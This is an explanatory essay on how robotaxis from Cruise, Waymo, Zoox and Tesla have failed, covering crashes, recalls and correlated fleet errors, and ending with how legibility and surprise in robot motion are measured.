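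A person driving behind the same pickup would see the tow truck, treat the two vehicles as one and stay back. The nearest human error is misjudging how far a long trailer will swing out on a bend, but drivers can usually correct their guess as they watch the trailer move.

Cruise gave a much fuller explanation of a crash in San Francisco on March 23, 2023, in which one of its driverless cars hit the back of an articulated bus (a long bus with a joint in the middle). According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that April, the software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. When the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept estimating the front section's movement, calculated that it was still going forward, and inferred that the rear would follow. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

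The essay in IEEE Spectrum gives a somewhat different account, in which the software calculated the position of the bus's back from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected accurate lidar data. Cruise's report is the more direct source. In both accounts, the software relied on a model of the bus over measurements of the part directly in front of the car. People also make assumptions about what they can't see, and a driver behind a bus may assume that the traffic beyond it is still moving. But an attentive driver who sees the back of the bus getting closer will brake anyway.

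### Floods and smoke

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. The car detected the water, and its software registered that the water might be impassable, but the car slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, the defect might cause the cars to slow for such water without stopping.

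So the error lay in the decision, and Waymo published no reason for it. The software may have treated stopping on a fast road as dangerous in itself, since another vehicle might hit the car from behind. This is a guess, but it would explain why the defect was limited to faster roads. Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing a final repair when it filed the report.

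Of the failures described here, driving into floodwater is the most like a human mistake. Plenty of attentive people do it too, and the US National Weather Service has for years run a campaign against it called "Turn Around Don't Drown". From the driver's seat it is hard to tell how deep the water is, or whether the road underneath is still there. Some people also take the risk because they want to get home or because the car in front got through, and those motives don't apply to an empty robotaxi.

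Testing may have given developers little practice with poor driving conditions. In the analysis of 2021 test reports that Khan and colleagues summarise, only 1% of the cases where a system performed inadequately involved errors about the operating conditions, such as misjudging the weather or the type of road. The cars may have judged conditions well, or the companies may have tested mostly in good ones.

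Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 after one of its cars drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). The head of NHTSA said that emergency scenes are not "edge cases", the engineers' term for situations so unusual that a design might reasonably ignore them. Human drivers also go too fast into smoke and fog, but they are less likely to do so where fire engines are parked, because they can infer from the engines that the smoke comes from a fire.

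### Misreading a crash

An automated car can also misinterpret a collision it has just had. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi without passengers and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

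Cruise commissioned reports on the crash from a law firm and from Exponent, an engineering company. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines into one in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is accelerating through 5.5 mph. |
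| −4.8 | The software predicts crossing paths for her and the Nissan but does not consider a collision between them. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without having braked. |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, and from then on classifies her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. |
| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking. |
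| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked at the moment she entered its lane. Hard braking from 18.4 mph takes about 14 feet, so a car that reacted within roughly a quarter of a second would have stopped in time. Few people could react that fast, but an attentive person would have had an earlier cue, because the Nissan hit the pedestrian in plain view 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi was then roughly 75 feet from the point where it later hit her, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped in a little over 50 feet.

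Cruise staff thought it "unrealistic" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an event, but Exponent concluded that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Koopman also objects that, before anything had gone wrong, the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It did so because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take care and slow down. NHTSA separately found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

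According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on this crash, filed in November, the car dragged the pedestrian because its software wrongly classed the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over. After a collision, the software either kept the car in place or pulled it out of traffic, depending on factors such as where the impact was. The pedestrian was low on the ground and close to the car, whose body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. An error in the map also contributed. But her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them without classifying them.

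According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent determined that the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. That was true before the Nissan hit her, but Koopman's timeline shows that tracking broke down afterwards, and that the robotaxi braked because something was in the road, not because it was still tracking a particular person.

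Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. People do sometimes drive on, either knowingly, as the Nissan's driver did, or unknowingly, as when a lorry driver feels a bump and takes it for the kerb. The robotaxi waited a twentieth of a second before driving on. Remote staff connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. They had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet in a delayed video.

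Cruise estimated that this defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 4.7 million miles. If each of Cruise's predicted collisions caused a serious injury, this defect alone would lead to about 5% to 47% as many such crashes per mile as human drivers have from all causes, so even a rare failure can matter to a safety comparison.

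### Braking for hazards that are not there

Cars sometimes brake hard with nothing in their way, which people often call phantom braking. Most of the published numbers concern driver assistance. The IEEE Spectrum essay reports that by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about phantom braking from owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. The German newspaper Handelsblatt later reported 1,500 complaints of braking problems in Teslas. These complaints were not necessarily checked and don't include mileage, so they can't give a rate even for driver assistance.

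The evidence about automated driving systems is much more limited. The essay states that many manufacturers' self-driving cars have braked this way, but it gives no counts and calls the cause a mystery. Khan and colleagues list "ghost objects" among the errors that researchers found in the 2021 test reports and in more than ten hours of video from test drives. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, passengers' videos showed cars braking sharply for no apparent reason and crossing into the wrong lane, according to the news site TechRound. Fortune (2025) reports that NHTSA contacted Tesla the next day. Clips from a launch for invited investors and influencers don't show how often this happens or why.

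NHTSA's later investigation of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, doesn't help explain these mistakes either, because NHTSA does not allege a driving error. It opened the investigation in September 2026 to examine how Tesla had certified that a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

Any automated car is likely to brake for some harmless things, because roads hold far more harmless things than dangerous ones. As an invented example, suppose that a car meets 1,000 harmless things, such as steam, shadows and plastic bags, for every solid obstacle in its path, and that its software misjudges 1% of each kind. The car will brake for about ten harmless things for every solid obstacle it correctly brakes for. Developers can reduce these false stops by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes,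 but then it will hit more solid obstacles. The low damage score of the Phoenix pole may have been a mistake of that kind.

False braking can also result from a wrong prediction about a real object. The Cruise car that stopped halfway through its left turn in June 2022 had correctly detected the Prius, but it braked because it predicted a turn that the Prius never made. People make both errors, for example when they brake for a shadow at night or for a driver who only seemed about to pull out, but they can usually tell a shadow from a dog with a second look.

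The essay also links false braking to rear-end collisions, which it reports are about twice as frequent for self-driving cars as for human drivers. Waymo's crash data don't show such an excess, though its cars may still brake unnecessarily without visibly adding to reported crashes.

### Has human error moved to the design office?

Mary Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, argues in her IEEE Spectrum essay that automation moves human error from driving to writing software. She calls such errors latent (hidden until something triggers them) and considers them far harder to mitigate than a driver's slip.

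The bus crash fits this description closely. Cruise introduced the defect with a software release on January 12, 2023, and 70 days passed before a bus moved in the way that triggered it. Waymo's school-bus failures are another example. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars set off past a stopped school bus because a feature meant to keep them from obstructing buses made them move. The developers had wrongly ranked one reasonable aim, not obstructing buses, above another, staying stopped for school buses.

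Cummings calls these errors of coding, which is too narrow. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise robotaxi that dragged the pedestrian. The system worked as designed, but its designers had not provided for a person low on the ground in front of the car. Koopman calls this a functional insufficiency. A programmer who checked every line for bugs could miss it, because the designers had left out a situation that the software had to handle. The Phoenix pole crash also involved the map, and the flood involved a decision about where and when the cars should drive. These are better described as errors of the design office, if that includes the people who draw maps and approve operating conditions.

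Automated cars also have to deal with other people's mistakes. A hit-and-run driver started the chain of events in San Francisco, and the tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a turn lane. Cruise's law firm stressed that the robotaxi would not have hurt the pedestrian if the Nissan had not hit her first. Koopman accepts that but points out that robotaxis will keep encountering such mistakes and have to respond sensibly to nearly all of them.

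The evidence supports Cummings more on how hard these errors are to find than on how hard they are to correct. Cruise changed its software two days after the bus crash, but nobody can correct a population of inattentive drivers that way. Some errors are also easier to find than others. Khan and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian test reports from 2014 to 2018, which already listed weather, construction, emergency vehicles and blocked lanes among the reasons why systems or test drivers gave up automated driving. Developers therefore knew years in advance which settings were difficult, but could less easily have foreseen particular mistakes, such as a car detecting a flood, slowing down and driving in.

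### Do the mistakes cluster?

Cummings expects the failures of automated cars to be hard to predict. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) make a related argument, mainly about language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. They write that people make mistakes at the edges of what they know. These mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and they increase with tiredness and distraction. People also tend to know when a problem is beyond their knowledge. A language model's mistakes are spread more evenly across easy and hard topics, and it is just as confident when it is wrong.

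Robotaxi failures cluster in particular situations. Waymo's cars hit 16 gates, chains and similar barriers in two years. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes a company notice that records five entries into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix on a single day in April 2026. Repeated trouble of this kind later led California to ban Waymo from its freeways until the company can show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

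Recalls exaggerate the pattern, though. A company can file one when it can describe a type of situation in which its cars go wrong, so an isolated error that fits no type will rarely lead to a recall. False braking is the best candidate for a failure that looks random, but it also has the least published evidence. Some apparent randomness may have regular causes. Cummings notes that a car may handle the same street differently in the morning and in the evening, possibly because the sun is at a different angle. A passenger would notice only that the car failed at a junction it had handled the day before.

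Schneier and Sanders's description of people doesn't fit driving perfectly either, because human driving errors depend at least as much on the driver's condition as on the difficulty of the road. In NHTSA's crash survey, recognition errors such as inattention were the largest group of driver errors, and drivers can be inattentive on even the easiest roads.

Their argument holds up better as an account of which situations are hard. Floods, smoke and construction zones are difficult for people too, so a passenger could guess that a robotaxi might struggle there. Few passengers would expect trouble from a pole in an alley or a pickup on a tow truck. Automated cars' errors do cluster, but some clusters are in situations that people would call easy.

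Automated cars are also better than chatbots at detecting when they are uncertain. The Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for the water. The Cruise car stopped dragging the pedestrian because a spinning wheel had put its software into a degraded mode; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. But in both cases the software responded too weakly or too late, and the Cruise car stopped without its software recognising that someone was underneath.

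## Why can many cars make the same mistake, and do repairs work?

Shared software is the most obvious reason many cars in a robotaxi fleet can fail in the same way, but it also lets a company correct an error in thousands of cars within two weeks. Human drivers can make the same mistake as each other too. Black ice can send a dozen cars off the same bend in one morning, and a badly placed sign can mislead more than one person. But drivers differ in eyesight, caution and local knowledge, so a hazard that catches one driver often doesn't catch the next.

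### A thousand cars and one closed ramp

Suppose that 1,000 robotaxis each come to a closed freeway ramp on the same night, and that each has a 1% chance of misreading the closure. If their errors are independent, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most nights would have between 4 and 16 failures. A night with no failures would occur about once in 23,000 nights, or 63 years.

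If the errors are instead perfectly linked, either every car misreads the closure or none does. The average is still 10 failures a night, but on 99 nights out of 100 no car makes the mistake, and on the other night all 1,000 cars drive up the closed ramp.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If each of *n* cars fails with probability *p*, and the errors of any two cars have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

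| Correlation between two cars' errors | Average failures per night | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (perfectly linked) | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by comparing two cars, but among 1,000 cars it more than triples the spread, because they form almost half a million pairs.

Police and remote staff can probably deal with ten stray cars a night, but not with 1,000 at once. Linked errors are also easier to miss in testing. In 30 nights, a company would see about 300 failures in the independent fleet, but would have a 74% chance of seeing none in the perfectly linked fleet.

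Cars in a fleet run the same software in different surroundings, so they can all have the same fault while only the few that encounter its trigger fail. Their errors are less strongly linked if many other cars handled the same trigger correctly, but companies rarely publish how many did.

### The school-bus release

All 50 US states ban driving past a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side) is extended. Waymo's cars repeatedly did this in the autumn of 2025, often because of the feature meant to keep them out of buses' way.

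That feature was not new. According to Waymo's recall report, the trouble began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, when a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The report does not describe the faulty prediction, but the software may have mistaken a stopped bus for one that was about to pull out. Programmers call this a regression, a fault in which a change to one part of the software breaks something that used to work elsewhere.

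Companies usually send a new release to a few cars first to catch faults before the whole fleet has it, but that did not catch this one. In the first known case, which Waymo dates to September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. By then the release had been widespread for about a week.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of a news report about one car. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that the likelihood of earlier similar incidents was "high", given that the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week. This inference was sound because the cars share software, whereas police can infer almost nothing about other drivers from one person's offence. The Austin school district counted 19 violations from the start of the school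 year, including one in which a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Atlanta's schools counted six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates them from May to November 11, so some may have happened before the August release. Waymo's engineers were looking into "increased rates" of passing school buses when they found the fault, which implies that the cars had sometimes done it before. If so, the release made an existing problem worse, and undoing its effect would not have fully solved it.

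On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release. The company sent it to all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall in December, after its safety board had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. In *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), by the San Antonio television station KSAT, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area". His statement did not include the rate of school-bus violations for the cars or for human drivers.

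Waymo's school bus violations continued after the software patch. Wilkins (2025), in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, reports a 20th case in Austin and at least one after November 17. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* says the school district counted at least five after the supposed fix. The two counts probably start from different dates, since the correction took 12 days to reach every car. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children travel to and from school, but the company declined.

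In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

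Neither statement settles the question. The cars had the faulty release for about two months, and the query came almost a year after the repair. If violations had continued at the old rate, well over three-quarters would have happened after the repair, even allowing for the summer holidays. A majority after the repair therefore shows that the repair did not end the violations, but their rate could still have fallen a lot. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because part of the period since March was school holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it. The first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

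### Closed freeways

Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more did the same on April 19. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the cases on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of planned closures and responded to them.

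On May 18, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area. A couple was riding in one of them, and their account made national news. This time the cars had driven between the cones that separated the closed lane from the open one. Waymo attributed this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car might, for example, treat slow traffic ahead as a hazard and use the empty lane behind the cones to get around it, which many human drivers stuck in a queue have considered but few do.

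Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day, planning to keep them off until it had found the root causes. On June 8 it decided to recall the software in 3,871 cars. The repair was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better, give those zones priority over other hazards, and slow down if they might already be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29. The final version of its recall report, dated July 2, still contained the "and/or" and left the field for the cause blank.

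After freeway service expanded to Austin, Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight entries between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo made a change to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On November 9, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

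The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses automated cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on November 11. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), from San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED, reports that, according to the department, these incidents happened after the corrective actions that followed May 18.

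Waymo then stopped driverless freeway driving everywhere else too, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the company as saying that none of the recent construction-zone encounters on US Route 101 caused a collision or injury, and that it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on other streets.

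On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* traces the second recall to a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer. Waymo had finished the repair for that problem on November 6, before it filed the recall, but was still working on the one for closed lanes. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November ones also include the sixth, so the newer cars' errors were evidently not independent of the older cars' errors.

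Waymo's reported counts don't show whether the June repair helped. The company reported 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The totals are similar, but by the fall the fleet had grown by about 16% and was driving on freeways in more cities, while restrictions had kept cars off some freeways in the spring. Turning the counts into rates would require the number of freeway miles driven or, better, the number of closures the cars passed correctly. The counts also contain less information than they seem to, because 12 of the 13 spring entries happened on just two days and are closer to two independent events than to 12.

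### When the cause is outside the car

Cars with faultless software can also fail together if they depend on the same thing. CBS News mentions that Waymo's cars shut down during a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, but doesn't explain why they did. Remote assistance is a likely shared dependency, because a junction with dead traffic lights is unusual enough that a car may request confirmation from staff of what it should do.

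A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how that could stop a fleet. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. If cars normally send 10 requests a minute, they rarely have to wait. If a power cut makes 400 cars send requests at about the same time, the last one waits ten minutes, probably in a junction, where it blocks other robotaxis that then also request help. No car has made a driving error, and each one stopped for a sensible reason. Similarly, the 20 Cruise cars that once stopped together had lost a connection they all needed.

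On July 4, 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck after San Francisco's fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) attributes this to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. Some cars waited so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove those that Waymo's roadside crew could not clear. One caught fire after driving over fireworks, but nobody was injured.

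The jam also caught human drivers, but a driver can talk to a police officer or follow a stranger's directions through a car park, and will usually notice a low battery in time to do something about it. The remedy also differs from that for the school buses. Better software might help a car leave a jam, but it can't open a closed road or recharge a battery. Keeping automated cars away from the fireworks, which were scheduled in advance, would have prevented most of the trouble.

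### One correction for every car

The best argument for automated cars here is how quickly they can be repaired. Waymo installed its school-bus correction in every affected car in 12 days and its construction-zone software in 13. Because it owns the cars, it did not have to notify owners and wait for them to visit a dealer. A city could use advertising, fines and cameras on buses to discourage human drivers from passing stopped school buses, but some would still do it years later. New drivers would also have to learn the rule, whereas a new robotaxi gets the corrected software on its first day.

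Software updates can also introduce faults. The August 2025 release changed how a whole fleet behaved around school buses within weeks, though the cars looked no different. Other changes are deliberate. According to Wilkins's 2025 article, Waymo had begun reprogramming its cars to drive more assertively because they had been too passive. Human drivers' habits seldom change that quickly, and never change in thousands of drivers on the same day.

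After the June 2026 recall, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo relied too much on this speed. He counts three problems (floods, school buses and construction zones) where Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed. He also thinks it should have investigated properly after the first closed ramp on April 11 instead of waiting for five more. He writes that in all three cases a recall came only after prominent news stories, although he grants that this doesn't prove the stories caused it.

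Koopman blames the type of fix. A company may try to keep its cars away from a hazard instead of teaching them to handle it, but then it has to know where every flood or closure is at any moment. The April measures fit his description well. They concerned closures planned in advance, and the next failure involved cones beside a lane that was still open. Koopman also wonders whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made Waymo's cars harder to correct. With this approach, one large model learns to turn sensor data directly into driving, so engineers have no single rule to edit. Waymo's recall reports don't include enough information to tell.

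Koopman's three cases can't show how often quick fixes fail. A fix that works leads to no second wave of incidents and probably no news story, so outsiders mostly hear about the failures. But Koopman points out that there may also be failed fixes nobody has heard of. Outsiders can't rule out either possibility until companies publish their fixes along with the incidents before and after them.

Events since he wrote have strengthened his case, though. Waymo prepared the June software as a full recall repair while its cars were off the freeways for more than a month, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The further change on November 6 lasted three days. Repairs can fail for reasons other than haste, for instance because closures come in more forms than the engineers had data for. *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, points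 to cones that have moved, temporary barriers and workers' gestures, none of which appears on a map drawn in advance.

Showing that a repair works takes a lot of driving. If cars pass *N* independent closures without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *N*. To show that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 passes without a failure. But cars with the same software that pass the same cones on the same night are not independent tests. If the 3,000 passes took place at only 100 different closures, they could provide little more evidence than 100 independent passes, which would rule out only failure rates above 3%. A large fleet collects miles quickly, but it also needs a variety of closures, and that depends on how often road crews set up new ones.

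The freeway ban also keeps cars away from a hazard, but freeways don't move, so Waymo doesn't need to know each evening where the cones are. However, passengers lose the faster route on every trip, including the great majority on which no lane was closed. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says this could make rides longer and change what they cost compared with Uber or Lyft.

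## How well can other road users read an automated car?

When a driver meets an automated car at a junction, the hardest thing to tell is often whether it will go or wait. Other people can see the car's position and speed, but it lacks some of the signals that drivers use to settle who goes first, and it sometimes hesitates where a person would move. Drivers can learn these habits, and there is some evidence that they use them to push in.

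### How drivers signal

Traffic rules don't settle every case in which two people want the same piece of road. People settle the rest by signalling, with devices built for it or through the way they drive.

| Signal | What people use it for | Does an automated car have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Announcing a turn or lane change | Yes |
| Slowing early | Offering to give way | Yes, if the software brakes early enough |
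| Creeping forward | Claiming the next turn at a junction | Yes |
| Eye contact | Checking that a driver has noticed you | No |
| Hand gestures | Waving someone on, thanking, apologising | No, and it may misread other people's |
| Flashed headlights | "Go ahead" or "keep out", depending on the place | It has the lights, but the message is ambiguous |

In an essay in The Conversation, researchers who study video of self-driving cars list five elements of movement that drivers combine to communicate: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. For example, a driver in a slow queue who lets a gap open is offering to let someone in, and a driver in a side street accepts by pulling out. The researchers argue that people clear up misunderstandings with a gesture, the horn or a glance, and that driverless cars can do none of these. This overstates the case, since Waymo's cars do use the horn,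 but a robotaxi has no face for others to look at.

When an automated car signals by moving, the movement has to be large enough for others to notice. Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of design, says in Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?* that the company's cars may nudge forward at an intersection to show that they are about to turn. An early Google car also crept forward at a four-way stop, according to Vice, but it moved too little and the other driver missed the signal.

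Formal signals can mislead too. Dan Avedikian, a passenger, told Michigan Public that his robotaxi in San Francisco had signalled a left turn and then not made it. He said he does the same thing himself but had not expected it from a robot. Waymo did not explain the incident in that report, but the car may have changed its route after it began signalling. Nobody was hurt, but an oncoming driver could have relied on the signal and turned left too. Two cars turning left from opposite directions can normally pass in front of each other, but they can collide if one goes straight on.

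### A measure of legibility

Most movement signals have no agreed meaning, so researchers need another way to judge how clear they are. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) formalised the difference between predictable movement, which matches what someone who knows the goal expects, and legible movement, which reveals the goal early.

The difference is the direction of the inference. Someone who knows that a friend is making coffee expects to see beans go into the grinder, while someone who sees the beans go in infers that the friend is making coffee. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) model both inferences mathematically by assuming that observers expect efficient movement. The most predictable path to a known goal is then the one that minimizes a measure such as length or effort.

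To infer an unknown goal, the observer considers how much cheaper each possible goal has become since the movement began. In the form set out by Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, the calculation is:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(cheapest cost from the start − cheapest cost from here)

The legibility score is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement. Each moment's weight is the time remaining, so early moments count most:

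legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) × (*T* − *t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

Here *T* is the total time that the movement takes.

Suppose a pedestrian at a crossing watches a car that is four seconds away and will either yield or go. At first, the pedestrian thinks both are equally likely. The table gives invented numbers for the probability that the pedestrian assigns to what each of three cars will actually do. Checking this probability once a second gives weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

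| What the car does | At the start | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows early and yields | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Holds its speed, brakes late and yields | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Slows down, then goes | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

After one second, the first car's slowing has cut the remaining cost of yielding by one unit more than the remaining cost of going. The odds that it is yielding are therefore *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. Its score is (4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.73 + 2 × 0.88 + 1 × 0.95) ÷ 10, or 0.69. All three cars leave the pedestrian fairly sure by the third second, but the other two score lower because for two seconds they gave the pedestrian good reason to misjudge what they would do.

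A legible movement, one that makes the goal clear early, is not always the movement people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa's main example is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. If it reaches straight for its target, it moves as expected but leaves the observer unsure which object it is after. If it curves away from the other object, the path is odder but the goal is clear sooner. A car that brakes earlier than it needs to makes a similar trade-off, since a pedestrian can tell sooner that it will stop, but a passenger who already knows this may find it sluggish. Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, movement that strayed too far from the expected path confused people and made them less confident about the robot's goal. People might likewise think a car was broken if it slowed to walking pace fifty metres before a crossing.

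The researchers developed the score for robot arms, and it depends on the observer knowing the machine's cost function, meaning what it tries to avoid and how strongly. Dragan and Srinivasa call finding the right cost function a key challenge. It is probably a bigger one for automated cars, because people judge them by what human drivers try to avoid, such as waiting. When a human driver sits at an empty junction for eight seconds, others conclude that the driver is letting them go or has stopped paying attention. A robotaxi that does the same may not have found a plan that its software accepts.

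Researchers can also measure legibility without a model by stopping a movement partway and asking people to guess its goal. Wallkotter and colleagues used the share of correct guesses as the benchmark for comparing ten scoring methods. They found that viewing angle affected how legible people judged a movement to be. This probably matters on roads too, since it is harder to see a car slowing down from directly in front than from the side.

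### A measure of surprise

A car can also be hard to read because it suddenly does something unexpected. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a paper by Waymo researchers, describes two established measures of surprise. *Surprisal* is how improbable an action was, calculated as the negative logarithm of its probability. *Bayesian surprise* is how much the action changes the observer's beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs before and after it.

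A driver following a robotaxi towards a green light might give it a 95% chance of driving on and a 5% chance of braking. If it brakes, the surprisal is −log₂ 0.05, or 4.3 bits. If it drives on, the surprisal is only 0.07 bits. If seeing the brake lights raises the driver's estimate of the chance that the car will stop completely from 5% to 70%, the Bayesian surprise is 0.7 × log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.05) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.95), or about 2.2 bits. A brief flicker of the brake lights might be just as improbable as real braking, but if it barely changes the driver's expectations, the Bayesian surprise is close to zero.

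To apply this to real traffic, Dinparastdjadid and colleagues used a machine-learning model trained on recorded traffic to predict where a vehicle will probably be over the next few seconds. They compared what a vehicle did with the model's prediction from about a second earlier. To measure belief shifts, they compared an older and a newer prediction about the same future moment. They also introduced two new measures, because the standard ones are awkward for continuous quantities such as position. One of these, Antithesis, counts only evidence that makes a previously unlikely outcome more likely, so it stays at zero through more of an ordinary drive than Bayesian surprise does.

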